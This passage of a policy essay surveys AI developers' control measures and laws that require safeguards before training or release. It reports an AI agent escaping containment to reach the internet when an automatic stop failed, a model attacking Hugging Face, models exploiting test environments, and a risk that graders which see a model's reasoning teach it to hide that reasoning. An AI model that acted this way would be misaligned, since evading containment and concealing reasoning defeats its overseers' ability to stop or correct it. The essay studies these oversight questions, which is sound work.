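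OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and looked for others by attacking its own defences. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

In November the company described a new central stopping system called Control Room. Each research task has its own identifier, and the software that runs a model needs permission from Control Room before the model can produce an answer. Control Room refuses the request if somebody has stopped the task. Another AI model monitors the one in training and can also order a stop. Output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and the delay occurs because the software briefly stores permissions.

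Control Room is also fail-safe, like the safety rods in Fermi's pile. If it breaks down or someone attacks it, no model can run until it recovers. In November this already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. Research teams no longer have to build their own stop mechanisms, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains. This design is much better than the one that failed in September, but it only shortens the time between a decision and its effect. A person or another model still has to notice the problem and decide to act.

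### Safety cases for training

Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, the structured arguments used for offshore platforms and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and accepts that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

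The proposal applies a control-first requirement unusually early, which makes sense because both incidents happened before release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documents should cover:

- **Alignment.** Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, using AI agents and human checks, and should penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with limits that block further training.
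- **Containment.** They should repeatedly attack their own isolated environments, using partly trained versions of the model, and fix the gaps they find. This includes every service that the model could reach during training.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert someone on call, and pause the run automatically before harm occurs. Developers should store records of what agents do where nobody can alter them.

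One recommendation is that the automated graders that score a model's work should not see its step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training might reward reasoning that looks good to the grader, and the model could learn to leave out anything the grader would penalize. The developers would then lose one of their few ways of finding out what the model was doing.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining, internal use or release. They describe good practice but include no standard for how much evidence is enough to continue, so two developers could read them and set very different requirements.

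Shaun Feakins and co-authors at the University of York, whose safety engineers have worked on safety cases for decades, criticised this line of work earlier in 2026. They argued that AI researchers had borrowed the idea from safety-critical industries but that their versions had significant limitations compared with established methods. The September incident illustrates the kind of gap an experienced reviewer might look for. OpenAI had stated its assumptions, which is good practice and made it easy to see afterwards which one had failed. But the passage it published does not mention stopping the model, and detecting a breach is of little use if nobody can end it. Asking what would happen after an alert might have revealed the faulty switch.

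OpenAI could fairly reply that engineers learned to write good safety cases by writing poor ones first, and that the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft still had a poor one decades after the method was invented. Karnofsky's defence of imperfect commitments also applies here, though it is more convincing while mistakes remain as small as the one in September.

### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out how the company decides whether a model may move from research to internal use and then to release. A model must pass a safety review to advance, which is a form of stage approval that the company itself grants.

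OpenAI uses different controls at each stage. In research, it relies mainly on containment, training models without live internet access and inside several layers of isolation. In internal use, staff can let a model reach the internet and the company's messages, code and infrastructure, so containment is much less effective. OpenAI depends more on alignment tests, systems that block dangerous actions, and close monitoring. At release, it also has to protect against misuse by very many customers. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects its safety cases to slow releases but give it more confidence in going ahead.

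The arrangement resembles the phases of a drug trial, except that a model in research can harm outsiders if its isolation fails, as it did in July. The first stage therefore isn't necessarily the safest.

Nobody outside OpenAI has to agree before a model advances. But on 16 November the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

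Critics say the access is narrower than OpenAI promised in September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the internal messages where staff discuss problems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can question employees on an approved list and may ask to speak to others. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The objection about access to employees is serious because the 737 MAX showed what can happen when independent officials don't know what the builder's staff know.

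California sued OpenAI in the same week. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested this claim.

The table shows when each of the main controls arrived.

| Control | Event that showed the need | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | Attack on Hugging Face, July | The control, but it failed |
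| Wider monitoring and a 30-minute limit for staff | Attack on Hugging Face, July | The event |
| Capability threshold for hacking | Astra reaches the Critical level, August | The control |
| Full security upgrades for Critical models | Astra reaches the Critical level, August | The event, though OpenAI paused work that lacked them |
| Check on whether a model stays within its limits | GPT-6.1 Astra fails it, September | The control, and it kept the model from release |
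| Automatic stop | Agent reaches the internet, September | The control, but it failed |
| Control Room | Agent reaches the internet, September | The event |
| Outside assessors based in the company | Attack on Hugging Face, July | The event |

Most of the controls that worked in advance were decisions, such as whether to release a model. The two that failed were equipment that nobody had tested hard enough.

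### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will use the time to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

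This control-first requirement applies earlier than any of OpenAI's pauses did, because the model doesn't exist yet. Anthropic can change how it will train the model, whereas OpenAI was trying to make an existing one safe. The weakness is that Anthropic hasn't published a test that its security or alignment must pass by January, so the company will judge for itself whether they are good enough to start again.

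Amodei thinks six weeks is a substantial concession when American companies are a few months apart and Chinese ones are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, including some of the most senior people working to make models more capable. It says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were, but Anthropic probably had a lot of security work to do.

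The delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks, and WPXI reports that its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's rise is only mild evidence against the idea that caution always lowers a company's share price.

### Fourteen days between models

Anthropic's other step concerns recursive self-improvement, the repeated use of AI systems to build more capable ones. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. It describes the wait as an experiment that may grow longer. Anthropic had said weeks earlier that AI was speeding up its research dramatically enough to meet the company's own threshold, so this control came after the event that made it necessary.

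Amodei calls the wait a first step towards a speed limit. It lengthens the time between generations of models without reducing each model's ability to improve its successor, much as delayed neutrons made Fermi's pile easy to manage by slowing the chain reaction.

That can still be useful, and more so as development speeds up. The table shows how long one generation would take if all progress stopped during the wait. The last column uses 75 days, the midpoint of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for the whole industry.

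| Time to build the next generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days | 195 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 105 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 82 days |

If each generation takes four months, a 14-day wait adds about 12% to that time. If AI could build its successor in a week, the same wait would make each generation take three times as long, and there could be at most 26 generations a year however fast AI built them. A 75-day wait would allow at most four. These figures overstate the effect, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, and it may be almost as good.

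The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that it takes six more generations of models before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world, and that nothing advances during each 14-day wait. He calculates that the policy would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and that the driver should stop.

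Häggström also objects that Amodei would accept the longer wait only if competitors did the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He wants companies to stop unilaterally and use the decision to raise awareness.

His arithmetic is fair given his assumptions. A fixed wait adds the same amount of time to each generation, and 84 days is very little if nobody uses them well. But the waits might be worth more than the days they add if researchers use each one to test the new model before it is used to build its successor. A fault found on day 10 could then keep an unsafe model out of that work. This depends on how much testing is possible in two weeks, and some faults take longer to appear.

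Besides the race objection, Amodei has another reason for not stopping alone. He believes that a leading company can get others to adopt safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that when Anthropic adopts a precaution, people who care about it choose to work there, and rivals copy it so that they don't lose recruits. He admits that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. OpenAI has followed Anthropic in bringing in outside assessors, which gives his theory some support, but political pressure after July would explain this equally well.

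*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, in People Matters, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since called for every developer to show sufficient safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They want common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to careless ones. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model.

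Developers can measure perplexity throughout training without asking the model to do anything dangerous, which is a practical advantage over tests of hacking or biology. They could therefore learn that a threshold was near before a model crossed it. But a low perplexity shows only that a model predicts text well. Two models with the same score could behave very differently if given network access, so developers would still need other evidence about safeguards.

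## Laws that require controls before an AI is trained or released

The common standards that Altman and Brockman want would restrain careless developers only if a government enforced them. So far, few laws require AI developers to have specific controls in place by a given stage, though many bills would. The table sorts the main laws and proposals by the earliest stage they cover.

| Law or proposal | Status | Stage | What must be in place | Who checks | Who can stop the work |
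|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Training, then internal use and release | An off switch, protection against theft and a safety protocol, then a risk assessment | The company, with a yearly outside audit | A court, if the Attorney General sued |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposed, November 2026 | Training, internal use and release | A risk assessment, and safeguards that match the model's ability | Government or licensed testers | A regulator |
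| FRONTIER Act | In Congress since June 2026 | Any stage, in an emergency | Safety assessments and incident reports | Independent auditors | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Sent to members of Congress, autumn 2026 | Release or use | Tests, a safety plan and a public report | Registered evaluators | A federal judge |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced, September 2025 | Release | Federal approval | The Energy Department | The Energy Department |
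| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Law, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Sale or first use | An assessment and human oversight, with a way to stop the system | Usually the company itself | National authorities |
| EU AI Act: most powerful general models | Applies since August 2025 | Release in the EU | Tests, risk reduction and security | The European Commission | The European Commission |
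| China's generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | Launch to the public | A security assessment | The company, then regulators | Regulators |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Release | A published safety framework and a report on the model | Nobody approves them | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Release | A published safety framework | Nobody approves it | Nobody |

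### An off switch before training

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train, as well as models made by retraining one of these on a large scale. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of 10²⁶ calculations.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to do two things before training a model. The developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control.

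The developer also had to implement a written safety protocol describing how it would test for dangerous abilities, when it would order a full shutdown, and how it could change the protocol. The protocol had to address the risk that somebody would use the model to create another dangerous one, and it had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it.

The bill was fairly precise about the harms it was meant to prevent. They included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The same thresholds applied to harm done by a model acting with little supervision, if a person doing the same thing would be committing a serious crime.

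Before using the model for anything except training and testing, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause one of these harms, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally. The bill therefore restricted use before release, whereas earlier American drug law had let a company hand out thalidomide without approval.

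But under SB 1047, a developer would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions, without needing anyone's permission. If it had not met them, the Attorney General could sue. A court could order the developer to stop, but could fine it only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million, plus damages.

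SB 1047 was therefore a control-first requirement without stage approval. The off switch shows why this is weak, because the bill required a developer to have one before training but did not require anyone outside the company to see it work. A yearly audit might have caught a faulty switch, but it could also have come months too late. OpenAI believed it had a working automatic stop until September 2026, when an agent reached the internet and the stop failed.

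As a partial remedy, the bill also required anyone who rented out enough computing power to train such a model to be able to shut down the customer's machines. If a developer rented its computers, the provider would then have had a second off switch, the kind of independent safeguard that safety engineers look for. Neither switch would have affected copies of a model whose weights the developer had published.

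### Why California's governor refused

Supporters of the bill argued that it required little that was new. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed*, a page written to promote it, pointed out that many developers already tested their models for dangerous abilities and had written safety protocols. A law would stop them from abandoning these precautions when competition increased. That argument looks stronger now than it did in 2024, because Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do.

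However, the bill would not have fully protected standards from competition. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have had to consider how the developer's protocol compared with those of similar companies. If all the companies had lowered their standards together, each would have found its own easier to defend.

Supporters also stressed that the bill would not affect small companies. The law firm Morgan Lewis agreed that it was unlikely to affect start-ups in the near term, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

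In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for refusing to sign the bill. First, it could give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest models and smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Second, its standards did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting, and were strict even for a large model's most basic functions. Third, it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

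Newsom therefore objected that the bill covered both too little and too much. His point about risky settings makes sense for a model that helps doctors or judges, but less so for harm that happens during training or internal use, before the model has any customers. His objection that the bill could create a false sense of security is better, though it is also a reason to extend the bill to smaller models.

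Newsom accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which makes his demand for evidence hard to satisfy. A later California Assembly analysis quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove useless, but that by the time the evidence is strong, it may be too late to reduce the risk. This is Collingridge's dilemma, which is less of a problem for a general control such as an off switch. Newsom's objection is more convincing against how the bill decides which models to cover.

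### Regulating the company instead of the model

A threshold based on computing power can become out of date because computing gets cheaper, so a rule meant for a few leading companies gradually covers ordinary ones. The $100 million condition in SB 1047 dealt with this. If the price of computing halves every two years, $100 million will buy 32 times as many calculations after ten years, so the bill would have covered only larger and larger models.

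Developers also learn to get the same ability from fewer calculations, which causes the opposite problem. Suppose the computing power needed for a dangerous ability falls by two thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is far below the threshold. SB 1047 required a state agency to update the number of calculations every year from 2027, but the agency could not lower the $100 million condition, so a dangerous model that cost less than that to train would still have escaped the bill.

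Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose avoiding the problem by regulating large developers instead of particular models. The rules would cover a company if, for example, it spent more than a set amount on AI research each year. They estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, because their products change too quickly for lawmakers to write rules for each one.

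Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that it is getting harder to tell what a model can do from how it was trained. Companies combine several models with other software, and a system's abilities depend partly on how much computing power it uses when it runs. Other dangers, such as an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems, don't depend on any one model. The attack on Hugging Face supports their argument, because a rule about how OpenAI ran its tests would have been more useful than one about the properties of a single model.

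Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach doesn't address Newsom's worry about small models, because a company that spends little could still retrain a powerful model that someone else has published. They also specify only which companies to regulate, leaving open whether those companies should have to publish reports or get a licence.

### Publishing a plan

California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but partly follows the company-based approach by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new frontier model, a report on the model's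 abilities, limits and safety assessments. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalty for breaking the rules is up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not require an off switch or any other particular control. A developer could publish a report admitting that its safeguards were weak and still release the model. The law does penalise large developers for breaking their own frameworks, but the penalty gives them a reason to promise as little as possible.

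The blogger thezvi thinks this has already happened. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy, so it has one document for the law and another "for real". OpenAI also has two documents. One, published in May 2026, explains how it meets SB 53 and European rules, while the other, its Preparedness Framework, includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. This isn't necessarily dishonest, but a company can weaken the stricter document without breaking the law.

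New York's governor, like California's, was willing to sign a law about disclosure but not one that could keep a model from being released. The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's SB 53, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois passed a third transparency law, SB 315, in 2026.

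Starting with disclosure was a reasonable way to deal with early ignorance of AI's risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers, while transparency would at least produce evidence for better laws later. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. But starting with disclosure relied on legislators acting quickly once the evidence arrived.

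### Europe postpones its checks

Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires AI systems for "high-risk" uses to be assessed before they go on sale or into use, much as EU law does for lifts. These uses include choosing job applicants, assessing credit and running critical infrastructure. For most of them, the company assesses its own system. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, and AI built into a product such as a medical device goes through that product's usual checks.

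Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya includes a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The Act's introductory text adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override.

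The requirement that a system stop "in a safe state" is better than SB 1047's requirement for prompt shutdown, because stopping some systems is dangerous. If an AI controls a power grid, engineers need to know what will run the grid once the AI shuts down. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider such disruption, but not to provide a safe way to stop.

None of this applies yet. The EU had planned to enforce the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq.

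The delay happened partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Because there was no agreed way to produce the required proof, the EU delayed the requirement instead of the products, so companies can keep selling these systems in the meantime. That may be acceptable for software that sorts job applications, since people can correct its mistakes, but not for a technology whose first failure might be irreversible.

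The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

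These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, restrict a model, or order its withdrawal from the European market. But the developer doesn't need approval first, and a company that keeps a model for internal use outside Europe may never come under these rules.

### China's test before launch

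China requires a check before launch. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard sets pass marks for the assessment. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

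The Chinese system shows that a government can make pre-launch approval routine when it knows what it wants to measure. But the standard mostly measures what a chatbot says, starting with whether its answers violate "core socialist values". A model could pass and still be able to hack computers or resist its developers. The rules also apply only to models offered to the public, so they don't cover training or internal use.

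### Voluntary checks and a narrow bill

American federal policy has relied on voluntary checks. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a small government body, test major new models before release. The institute could advise the companies but had no power to delay a release.

In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with measures such as safety assessments by internal and outside auditors. It may make outside assessment normal, but nobody can enforce it, so a company that failed its audit could go ahead anyway.

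Anthropic then sent members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

The government would have very limited power to stop a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. The disaster would also have to be caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped from its developer. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

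This puts the burden of proof on whoever objects, so a company could release a new model if nobody could tell whether it was dangerous. The bill would also override some state laws on AI safety. Its strict conditions would protect companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but the conditions suit dangers that give clear warning and leave time for a court hearing.

### Amodei's five principles

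Amodei proposed something much stronger on 30 November. His principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News, a Japanese site, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe them in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess its alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
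2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would have access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. **A waiting period.** A much more capable model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
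5. **Pacing.** Regulators could block the training or use of models that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

In June, Amodei had asked only for a power to block or reverse a model's release. Extending that power to training and internal use matters because the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas his company's draft would have overridden some state laws.

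Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, agrees with many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He points out in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that the narrow draft is the only federal bill the company has supported. He suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to endorse it publicly.

A risk assessment before training has to rely on the previous model's behaviour and the developer's plans, because the new model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. Assessors can still inspect the developer's security, monitoring and off switch, which should all exist by then. The first principle would therefore work better for checking these safeguards than for forecasting what the model will be able to do.

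### What an approval would be worth

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that approving models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They fear "safety-washing", in which companies carry on as before but with official approval.

Even a poor test can reduce risk if companies don't respond to it by taking more risks. Suppose one in 20 new models is dangerous and tests catch half of the dangerous ones. If companies submitted 20 models, an average of one dangerous model would be released without tests and 0.5 with them. But if approval reassured customers and investors so much that companies submitted 40 models instead, the average would return to one. Missing half the dangerous models would also be unacceptable if a single one could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

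thezvi has a related concern about risk reports. He finds those from the leading companies revealing, but he doesn't know how to write a requirement that an unwilling company could not satisfy on paper. Embedded evaluators might help, since they could compare the report with what employees actually do.

The waiting period depends less on good tests, because it gives people time even if no one can measure the danger. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, thinks 60 to 90 days is too short and would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. The proposed power to extend the wait would partly address this concern, but the agency would need some evidence to justify an extension.

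The fifth principle relies most heavily on tests. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, which become outdated as methods improve. He doesn't propose values for these thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. Until that agency can say how much safety a given capability requires, neither companies nor regulators will know when work on a model has to stop.

### Regulators' mistakes and companies' advantages

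Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, thinks the plan's weak point is the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would hold the kill switch. Amodei had touched on this in June, when he accepted that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He wanted to limit their power to four specific risks, with protection against political favouritism.

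Dean Ball raised a similar objection to the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval before release. A company that released a system without complying would face a fine of $1 million a day. That is $365 million a year, roughly what it can cost to develop a leading model, so a rich company might decide to pay.

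Officials with a veto can make mistakes, and the history of medicines suggests they will sometimes delay useful products for years. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal, as they do for lifts and drugs. They must also decide whether a company may go ahead if officials miss a deadline, as drug companies could under the 1938 law.

Le Pogam also argues that rules designed for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. Critics made the same complaint in May 2023, when Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency to license the most powerful models. Rules that exempt small companies protect most start-ups, but not a company that is growing into a rival of the largest ones. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.5% of its revenue on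 it, while one that had just reached $500 million would spend 10%. Lawmakers could phase in the duties, though a newcomer's model may be as dangerous as a larger company's.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have relied on private certifiers instead of a government agency. The state would have approved the certifiers, and developers who earned a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Experts might be easier to recruit this way, but certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. Amodei also accepts licensed private testers, but he thinks complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from liability if it was careless.

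### What the new Congress may do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. AP reported on 4 December that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas for regulating AI could become law. The leading ideas include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Members also disagree about whether federal rules should override state ones.

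Some plans would require approval or proof in advance. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. Others have suggested federal charters for AI companies, like those for banks. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator, supports an independent agency with powers like the FDA's, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Representative Lori Trahan plans a bill that would have independent experts evaluate leading models against set standards, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*.

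The bills with the best chance of Republican support would mostly let the government intervene later. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two of them. The FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents.

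The FRONTIER Act covers every stage, which is an advantage over SB 53, but the government would have to recognise the danger in time. An order under the Kill Switch Act might come too late if the first incident was irreversible. The requirement to have the switch is more useful, particularly if Congress also requires regular tests. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly wants to go further and prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, which would be a control-first requirement in the strict sense.

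Trump opposes binding rules and can veto any of these bills. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 250 seats in the House. They need 60 votes to get most bills through the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

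Congress could attach smaller measures to bills that Trump can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. It can also investigate without his agreement. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

80,000 Hours expects that strong rules would need another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face to win enough votes. It advises people to draft good legislation now, because Congress may act within weeks of such an incident, when voters are angry and many members know little about AI. Drafters could start from SB 1047's off-switch clause and add a requirement to test the switch, since OpenAI's failed.
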